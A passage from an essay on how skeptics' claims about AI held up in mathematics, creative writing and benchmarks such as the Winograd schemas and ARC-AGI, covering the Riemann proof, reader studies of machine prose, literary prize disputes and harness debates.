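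Many people objected that nobody could read the proof. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge also predicted that others would greatly simplify the proof. Within five days somebody had posted a version that cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it, which weakened the objection about length. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to distil the ideas, which is another forecast that could fail.

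The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2000, has had to decide whether the AI proof qualifies. "We haven't decided," its president, Martin Bridson, said on 4 December in Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, noting that the rules predate AI. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that formal verification was not enough, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The prize rules already required general acceptance by mathematicians before any AI could have won, so that condition does not move the goalposts. The demand for understanding is a stricter reading of the rule, though mathematicians have usually accepted a proof because some of them understood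 it.

### What each claim risked

| Date | Claim | Who made it | What happened next | Could a result refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | FrontierMath will resist AI for several years | Tao | Models solved nearly all of it within two | Yes, and results did |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 found old solutions to Erdős problems, not new ones | Bloom | OpenAI's Weil deleted the announcement | Yes, but it was right |
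| Feb 2026 | Correct AI proofs have a 19th-century flavour | Abouzaid | The Riemann proof drew on most of the last 50 years of number theory | Yes. It was true of the proofs he had seen |
| May 2026 | One famous result may only reflect a wide search | Hoel | OpenAI released 377 results in October | Yes, if companies report their failures |
| July 2026 | AI cannot yet write a long, delicate proof | Buzzard | Claude and Alpöge produced a far longer one in four months | Yes. Dispute remains over Alpöge's share |
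| July 2026 | Machines ask abysmal questions | Buzzard | Some of their questions have surprised experts | Yes, but nobody has agreed on a measure |
| Aug 2026 | The August methods will not lead to the Riemann hypothesis | Maynard | A proof came by another route | Yes, but it has held up |
| Aug 2026 | AI has built no substantial new theory | Schneier on Security | Undecided until people digest the Riemann proof | Yes |
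| Aug 2026 | The real product of mathematics is human understanding | Collas | No proof bears on it | Not by any proof |
| Nov 2026 | AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone | Marcus | Nobody can now rerun the attempt without the answer in circulation | Hardly |

The clearest example of a claim that no proof could refute comes from the mathematician Benjamin Collas. His *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding. A machine could settle every open problem without contradicting this. But Collas was saying what mathematics is for, and people need not give up a value because a machine got good at something else. A mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* imagined Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet reading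 "Cancer can be cured," and made the similar point that people would want to learn something from the answer. Such a view becomes a claim about what machines cannot do only if its holder adds that machines will never help people understand, and a machine that explained its proofs well would refute that.

A worse kind of claim survives because its defenders relabel any counterexample. In March 2026, a commenter in mean_mistreater's forum thread *Further human + AI + proof assistant work on Knuth's "Claude Cycles"* (2026) described the circular reasoning. Someone says that AI cannot discover new mathematics, AI discovers something, and the person concludes that it cannot have been new because AI discovered it. This is Flew's Scotsman again. The commenter was careful not to accuse anyone in the thread, and none of the people in the table argued this way. Schneier and his co-author came closest,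 since someone could always call a new theory a recombination of old ones. They could have reduced this risk by naming an existing theory as an example of what they meant.

### Knuth and Litt

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, was unimpressed by ChatGPT when he put 20 questions to it in April 2023. It invented the chapter structure of a Leon Uris novel, according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*. He described the experience as "studying the task of how to fake it".

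Then in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Knuth had worked on for several weeks. The problem involves m³ points, each with three coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, and each arrow raises a different coordinate by 1, going back to 0 after m − 1. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3 there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each trip uses 27 arrows. Knuth had solved that case and wanted a method for every larger m.

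Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, retraced how Claude found the solution. His friend Filip Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words and told it to write down its progress after every attempt. Claude tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and random search, and concluded at one point that search could not give a general construction and that it needed "pure math". On its 31st attempt, about an hour after starting, it found a rule that worked for every odd m it tried. Knuth proved that the rule works for all odd m and showed that it is one of exactly 760 rules of its type.

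Knuth also reported the failures. Stappers had to restart the session after errors and keep reminding Claude to take notes. Claude got stuck on even values of m and eventually could not run its own programs properly. A skeptic's fallback claim based on the even case would not have lasted long. Within days, another of Knuth's friends had a program for even values from an OpenAI model, and a newer model then wrote a 14-page proof that Knuth called apparently flawless.

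Knuth opened his note by saying that he would have to "revise my opinions about “generative AI” one of these days". He openly changed his mind, though less completely than Hofstadter did, because he named the evidence but did not state his new opinion.

After AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). He was probably right that nobody could see such a proof coming, though it was little more than a year away. He also listed possible obstacles to AI research, including long-term planning and a lack of training data.

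In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers as good as the best of 2025. He offered odds of three to one, so he must have thought he had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. In February 2026 he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", as Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reported, which means he then put his chance below 50 per cent. He said he had changed his mind slowly over the year.

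The Riemann proof does not settle the bet. The terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, require an AI to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. It must do so without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Alpöge guided Claude for months and released code instead of a paper. Litt is also the judge, so he could have said nothing until 2030 and then found fault with whatever papers the AI wrote.

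## Creative writing: who decides when there is no score?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but no program can settle whether a poem is good. Readers can judge it instead, and their verdict depends on who they are and what they are told about the author. Some skeptics, beginning with Ada Lovelace, claimed only that a machine's writing would not be the machine's own, not that it would be bad.

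### Turning Lovelace's remark into a test

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything", but in the same notes she said it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity" if someone first expressed the relations between musical notes as rules. She denied that such music would originate with the engine, since it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

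Turing considered a variant of Ada Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. Surprise is too easy a test, since even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who has misjudged the answer. Turing also doubted that people originate things in any stronger sense, because a person's original work may develop from what they were taught.

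Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a stricter test in 2001, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complained that Turing's imitation game had encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. A program passes the Lovelace test if it produces something through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fault, and its designers cannot explain how, even though they know its structure and everything stored in it.

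In 2001 this was a demanding test for a story-writing program, because its designers had usually written its rules and could trace any sentence back to those rules. Large language models make the word "explain" ambiguous. Nobody can say in detail why a model produced a particular metaphor, so on one reading every chatbot passes, even with a bad poem. But the developers know all the numbers in the model and could repeat the arithmetic that produced each word. If that counts as an explanation, no computer program can ever pass, however good its poem.

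Selmer Bringsjord, the philosopher and computer scientist who led this work, still holds that fooling people proves little. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) summarizes his view as being that a program that sounds human may show only how cunning its makers are.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more practical version called the Lovelace 2.0 test, described in New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014). A judge asks the program for a work that meets several conditions, such as a story with certain characters and events, and a referee makes sure that an ordinary person could do it. The test is easy to apply, but a dull story can pass it. Chatbots now routinely meet requests like these. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations with chatbots and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including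 scripts, role play, fan fiction and erotica.

### Hofstadter hears a new mazurka

Douglas Hofstadter did make a claim about quality. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that programs would find no new kinds of beauty in music for a long time. He called it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap mail-order music box might soon produce pieces Chopin or Bach might have written had they lived longer.

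In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he describes playing it several times "with mounting confusion and surprise". It had a few glitches, but it sounded nostalgic and rather Polish to him, and he would not have doubted its expressiveness if someone had told him a person wrote it. He asked how emotional music could come from a program that had "never lived a moment of life".

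Cope had started EMI in 1981 while putting off a commission, according to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*. The program looks for patterns that recur in a composer's works, chops the works up and reassembles the fragments. Each melodic line has to flow from one fragment to the next much as lines do in the originals, and each fragment has to appear at a similar point in the new piece as it did in the old one. Hofstadter said he would have paid little attention if he had only read this description, but playing the music changed his mind.

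He then played audiences short pieces by Bach and by EMI, and about two-thirds of listeners usually identified the real Bach. When he played a piece by Chopin and a mazurka by EMI at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's mazurka for the real Chopin.

Hofstadter wrote that to dismiss EMI as "trivial" would have been "cowardly and dishonest". He could have defended his earlier view by arguing that EMI had only produced more of Chopin's kind of beauty, and that a program that took Cope more than a decade was hardly a twenty-dollar music box. In his gloomier moods he concluded that either Chopin, music or the human mind was a lot shallower than he had thought.

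A less gloomy possibility is that the feeling Hofstadter heard came from Chopin, as EMI's fragments did. His prediction would still be wrong, but the result would be weaker evidence that minds are shallow. The same doubt applies to any language model that imitates an author whose books it was trained on.

In February 1996, Hofstadter told a reporter that he would find it terrible if a computer composed artistic music, and by then he had already begun to see it happen.

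### Readers who do not know who wrote what

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh ran a well-known test of machine poetry. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of famous poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. According to Smithsonian magazine, each of 1,634 participants read five real poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They did slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, people who were not told who wrote the poems rated the machine's more highly than the real ones.

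Porter and Machery suggested that the participants found the machine's poems easier to follow and, because they expected to like human poems more, took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the result weaker evidence that the machine wrote well. Someone who prefers a clear imitation of T. S. Eliot to Eliot may not enjoy Eliot. In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis kept the claim that the machine's poetry is poor and rejected the participants' judgment.

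A better test would ask people who read closely for a living. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. These writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, following instructions that specified the content. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

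The models first worked from instructions and a few examples. Then the researchers *fine-tuned* ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. They did this for 30 of the authors. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage:

| Readers | Question | Instructions only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
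| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | about 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | about 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | about 57% | 70% |

The researchers report the right-hand figures, and the figures for "instructions only" are calculated from their odds ratios. The odds ratio of 8.16 for style means that readers chose the machine 74 per cent of the time, not eight times out of nine. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which are the inverse, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, and odds of 2.86 to 1 are equivalent to 74 per cent.

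In 2025 the trained writers rejected ordinary chatbot prose by a wide margin but preferred fine-tuned prose by a modest one. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) counts preferences differently but reports the same reversal among experts, who preferred the human writing 82.7 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and the machine's writing 62 per cent of the time after it.

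The general readers liked the machine's writing from the start, but they barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after, while the trained writers scored 0.41 and 0.67. The majority preference of general readers therefore combines very different tastes. It may be the right measure for a publisher who wants to sell books, but not for the jury of a literary prize.

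The contest also suited the machine in some ways. It had processed every book by the author it was asked to imitate, and few good writers spend their time on imitation. Somebody else had decided what each passage was about, and at 450 words, or about a page and a half, nobody had to keep a plot going. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet do that over thousands of words, but thought it was only a matter of time. The result refutes the claim that a machine cannot write a page that experts prefer to a good writer's, but it does not show whether a machine can write a fine novel of its own.

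Work from 2026 has not settled who decides whether machine writing is good. *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant, lists what professional writers have disliked in machine fiction, including clichés, missing subtext and moralizing endings, and notes that newer models are improving. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) describes a small blind test of short drama scripts in which a professional screenwriter preferred the machine's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. If each choice were a coin toss, the machine would win at least 9 pairs about 30 per cent of the time.

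Researchers would like programs to judge stories because human readers are slow and expensive. In a blind comparison of stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's scores differed from people's on all eleven qualities and strongly favoured machine-written stories. An enthusiast who cites a model's praise for AI fiction is therefore relying on a biased judge.

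### What the words "written by AI" do

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. Nature Asia reports that those who thought they were reading AI poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, even when a human had written the poem.

Enthusiasts can fairly describe some of this as prejudice, because the qualities included rhythm, which readers can hear in the lines no matter who wrote them. Critics who find a text lifeless are therefore unreliable judges if they know a machine wrote it, and so are admirers who know.

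Knowing who wrote a text can be a good reason to value it differently. A love letter is worth less to the person who receives it once they learn that a friend of the sender wrote it, even though the words are the same. Whether an author label is a distraction or a relevant fact depends on whether the skeptics' claim was about the words alone. The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang says the claim was always about more than the words.

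### Chiang and the decisions in a novel

In August 2024 Chiang published an essay in *The New Yorker* called "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", and he has explained the argument in several interviews since. It goes roughly like this:

1. A work of art is a concentrated form of intention. A novelist decides on every sentence.
2. A person who types a short request into a chatbot makes only a few decisions.
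3. The program fills in the rest, and nobody has decided it.
4. The result is therefore diluted intention, which Chiang does not accept as art.

If a 50-word request produces a 5,000-word story, the program has supplied a hundred words for each one the user chose. "You cannot specify a lot in a short text prompt," Chiang said in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024).

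Chiang does not claim in any of these steps that the story will read badly. In *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), he asks people to imagine a machine that makes a deeply moving picture at every press of a button. He thinks nobody could be enraptured by each picture, because knowing that the next press will bring another makes them all disposable. He adds that some enthusiasts would call this irrational if nothing measurable set the pictures apart from those in a museum. He answers that the value of art lies partly in its context, including how it was made. He said this in June 2025, four months before the study in which trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model, so he was not revising his view in response to its result.

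The argument is strongest against the laziest use of AI. People who give a program many detailed requests, discard most of the output and rewrite the rest make far more decisions than step 2 allows. Chiang compares users to someone who describes a plot at a library kiosk and has not written the book they receive, because a librarian found the nearest match and changed the names. Chiang admits that a language model's output may not be so close to its sources, but does not think this changes the ethics. The comparison is persuasive mainly because the librarian copies a whole book, so it is weaker for a program that does not.

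Other replies dispute step 1. Dada and surrealist artists left much to chance and automatic writing, and Matteo Wong's reply to Chiang in *The Atlantic*, quoted on timboucher.ca, argues that making fewer decisions need not mean less vision or meaning. The example of the novelist Philip K. Dick offers Chiang a partial answer. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, but he still wrote the sentences himself. This answer does not cover the surrealists who tried not to choose their sentences at all.

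The critic Henry Oliver accepted that AI was writing bad poetry but not that it always would. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) found it mysterious that models so capable at other things made so little progress in art, whereas Chiang thought the nature of the technology explained it. Oliver's view is easier to refute, since a good poem would refute it. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* raises a separate concern, that AI could make art and still leave culture with less variety.

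Step 3 assumes that the program itself decides nothing in the sense that matters. Chiang defended something close to this in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) reports his point that a model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without anyone thinking it has created two conscious men. The helpful chatbot that talks to a user is, he argues, just as fictional. If he is right, a model's story contains no intentions except the user's, however good the story is. Reader studies can therefore no longer refute the argument, just as a machine's exam results cannot refute Searle's Chinese room argument.

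Chiang has also made claims that events could refute. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), he said it was hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work. He guessed that its potential for creative writing was comparable to that of scanography, a small branch of art made with digital scanners. That guess was already wrong if he meant how many people would use AI, but if he meant how much good writing would come of it, readers will have to decide, and he has given them no test for doing so.

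### Prizes

Literary prizes are the closest thing writing has to a championship, and several have had to deal with AI since 2025. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list on James Yu's website, records many of the cases.

The clearest success for a machine came in 2025, when a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that AI had generated a large majority of it. Unlike the 450-word passages, the novel was long and did not have to imitate a famous author. It was popular genre fiction, which readers may judge more by its story than by its prose. AlphaPolis cancelled the printed book and the comic version and changed its rules.

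Another Japanese prize, named after the science fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi, allows AI. Its organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award as partly AI-made, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. The grand prize winner had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another winner extensively reworked material from ChatGPT. A third said that the process felt more like "choosing" than "writing", which is close to Chiang's objection, though this winner didn't mind.

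Other arguments were about who had written a text. In May 2026 people accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI, and the detection program Pangram flagged his story. The Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that he had not used AI, and he won the overall prize at the end of June, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). The magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since 2012, stopped doing so, according to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026).

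In October *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated. The story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, had just won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. Vauhini Vara, the novelist and journalist who wrote the article, also called the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes" (allAfrica, *It's My Work, I Stand By It*, 2026). Kundizeza said that it was his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize's organizers cleared him in November after interviewing him and examining data from his drafts. They also introduced declarations about AI use for future entries.

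If they were right, a person wrote a story that one reader found full of clichés and the judges found the best of the year. In that case, clichés are poor evidence that a machine wrote something. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram never mistook a human passage for a machine's. But the human writers came from top American writing programmes, so the result doesn't answer Kejera's charge of bias. Pangram also caught only 3 per cent of the passages by fine-tuned models, so a writer who took some trouble would probably get past it.

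In France, the novelist Thélyson Orélien won a prize from the bookseller Fnac in 2026, then lost a place on the longlist for the Goncourt, the country's most famous literary prize, after similar allegations. Orélien denied that a machine had written any sentence. The publisher, Boréal, dropped Orélien in October after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the working files, but said it still did not know how much AI had contributed.

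Fnac's jury liked the book before anyone questioned its authorship, and the publisher did not need to show that the prose was poor. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, a response to a new French prize for machine-made novels, Dancey-Downs openly defends excluding machines regardless of quality. A prize can reasonably exist to reward writers, as a marathon exists to reward runners and not motorcycles. But if a jury excludes machines by rule, its choices are not evidence that machines write worse.

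### From "it will read badly" to "no one meant it"

Most critics in this debate did not begin by predicting bad machine writing and then, when it improved, start arguing that writing needs a mind behind it. Geoffrey Jefferson was already asking for felt emotion behind the sonnet in 1949, and in 2001 Bringsjord and his colleagues rejected tests based on output alone. Chiang was making the same argument about intention in interviews from 2024 onwards, before machines had beaten trained writers in a blind test.

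Most critics who claimed that the writing was bad have either kept claiming it or conceded. Davis still judged the poems as poems in 2024. Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, had described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", which fairly describes the unaided chatbot prose that the trained readers rejected. Hofstadter conceded to EMI, and the thought that the program had felt nothing upset him instead of comforting him.

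Many people have joined the two claims, saying that machines will write badly because they have nothing to express. Blind tests with readers have now refuted that for short passages in a known style. Someone who believed it can still say that a text without an author's intention is not art, but has to admit that the missing intention did not show in those passages. Nobody named here has changed position this way without admitting it, though people who did so silently would be hard to find.

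Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that, in interviews after the experiment, the writers who took part were less confident in their own taste after learning that they had preferred the machine's prose, and questioned what good writing is. They did not simply object that the machine lacks feeling, though they had the best opportunity to do so.

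## Skeptics who fixed their test in advance

Daniel Litt bet money against AI-written mathematics papers and later said he expected to lose. Skeptics who set terms in advance are much easier to judge, because anyone can compare those terms with the result and with what the skeptics said next. A few have designed a test they thought a machine could pass only with some deeper ability. Others have bet against a named opponent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks publicly grades his own dated predictions every January.

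### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that asks what the pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." People answer "the trophy" without noticing the ambiguity, and if "large" is changed to "small" they answer "the suitcase". Levesque called such a pair of sentences a *Winograd schema*, after an example Terry Winograd published in 1972. He thought a machine would need common sense about objects and containers to get both versions right.

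The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that ignores the last word, for example by always choosing the nearer noun, will be right half the time on average. People are right about 95 per cent of the time.

Six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016. The best scored 58 per cent and the others did no better than chance. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent with a language model, and by November another team had reached 90.1 per cent.

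Some people had expected that programs would pass the test and that this would reveal little. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the test's sentences. He feared that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would solve one narrow puzzle by "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and learn nothing about understanding. At a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the organizers whether they would really be convinced of a program's intelligence if it passed.

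They were not convinced, and Davis, Gary Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, another organizer, joined Kocijan to write a retrospective, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They admitted they had believed that solving the challenge would lead to machines that could do things people had considered uniquely human. They wrote that the test had been easy for people and easy to mark, as they intended, but had not measured common sense. People use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, and the organizers had wrongly assumed that machines would have to do the same.

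In the retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues made an open admission about the test, but they still thought that language models had little reliable common sense. They had some evidence for this that was independent of the models' success. Other researchers had found that word association gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. For example, people talk about repairing a roof and removing a fallen tree. When researchers tightened the scoring and changed the form of the questions, the models' results dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that this work did not cover the newest models, which needed no special training for the task.

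In the retrospective, they also suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They did not say how well a machine would have to do to persuade them, so this second proposal committed them to less than the first. Chatbots now do both of these things every day, at least for tasks on a computer.

### Chollet's coloured grids

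François Chollet published his ARC puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In a puzzle that Willison reproduced, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle the line crosses blue. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much.

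In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with a grand prize for an open-source program that scored 85 per cent on ARC at low cost. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that children could solve the puzzles, while language models did badly because they fetched stored patterns instead of adapting to something new. He also said in advance that beating ARC against the spirit of the test, for example by training a model on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, would not necessarily be progress towards general intelligence.

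Six months later OpenAI tested its new model o3 on ARC with the organizers. GPT-3 had scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5 per cent by 2024. The table gives the o3 results on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote for the foundation that runs the competition:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
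|---|---|---|---|
| Low computing | 6 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High computing | 1,024 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Chollet had reason to invoke his exception. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the organizers had not tested a version trained without them. The expensive setting used 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one to gain about 12 points. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. Chollet mentioned all this but still called the result a genuine breakthrough, not merely brute force. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. In 2025 he said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn whatever a person can, in about five years instead of ten.

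Chollet still held that making older language models bigger would never have produced o3's result. He thought o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in ordinary English, until it found one that worked, which resembled an approach he had recommended earlier. But he admitted that he was speculating, and an OpenAI researcher described o3 as a language model with further training by trial and reward. If that description is right, whether a language model had learned to adapt to new puzzles depends on how much extra training a model can have and still count as a "language model", which Chollet had not settled beforehand.

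Melanie Mitchell was harder to satisfy. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she argued that entrants in the 2024 competition had undermined ARC's aims by fine-tuning a model on altered copies of each puzzle's examples and generating many candidate answers. ARC was meant to test learning from a few examples with little computing. Her complaint is about the method, so it would be just as fair if the programs had scored 20 per cent.

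The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 differed from the one that had beaten ARC in December 2024, which nobody outside OpenAI could use. At its medium setting, the public model solved only about half of the same kind of puzzle.

### Did the next test come before the last one fell?

ARC has had three versions and will soon have a fourth, as an accuser will point out. But work on the second version began in 2022, two years before the competition started. The organizers' technical report on the 2024 competition, published two weeks before the o3 result, described weaknesses in the first version and plans to replace it. When Chollet announced the o3 scores, he also said that work had begun on a third version in a completely different format.

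| Version | Launch | Best AI scores at launch | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, the following year) | Beaten in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 91.25% in the offline competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |
| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | | |

Chollet had also predicted that o3 would score below 30 per cent on the second version, even with a great deal of computing, and that a smart person would score above 95 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that language models without extra reasoning scored 0 per cent and reasoning models scored in single digits, so he was right about o3. He was less accurate about people. The average volunteer solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles, although at least two people had solved each one.

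The first competition on this version, in 2025, ended with a best score of 24 per cent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later four teams passed 85 per cent, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes this as the first ARC Grand Prize anyone has won. The organizers had kept their 85 per cent threshold for two and a half years, and they paid the prize when it was met.

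Another entrant's system supports part of Chollet's diagnosis. In December 2024 he had said that o3's main weakness was that it reasoned in English, so it could not run its programs to see whether they worked. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write programs, test them on the examples and revise the answers. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours to run.

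The third version replaces the grid puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of colours and a set of allowed moves, and has to discover what the moves do and how to win. Chollet (2026) reported that volunteers had solved every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The score also accounts for efficiency by comparing the player's number of moves with that of a typical person who completed the level.

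At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores barely moved at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score by July as 7.78 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues claimed about 99 per cent on the public games with their own software around the models.

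Then a dispute began about that surrounding software, called a *harness*, which passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each step. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

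OpenAI had a fair point, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but so did the foundation, which wanted to compare companies' models under identical conditions. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent when it could keep its reasoning. The choice of harness can change a score by 30 points or more, but with either setup the best scores had risen from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent in nine months.

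In September, ARC Prize conceded that its hypothesis had failed for the leading models. Its researchers had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, but Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. The researchers still denied that Astra was AGI, but they had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

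Most of the accusation fails for the second and third versions, because their makers started on each one before the previous version was beaten. The accusation is stronger for the fourth. In September, there was already a near-perfect score on the third version, but the foundation was still "actively exploring" what the next test should measure. By December it was planning a version about inventing new ideas.

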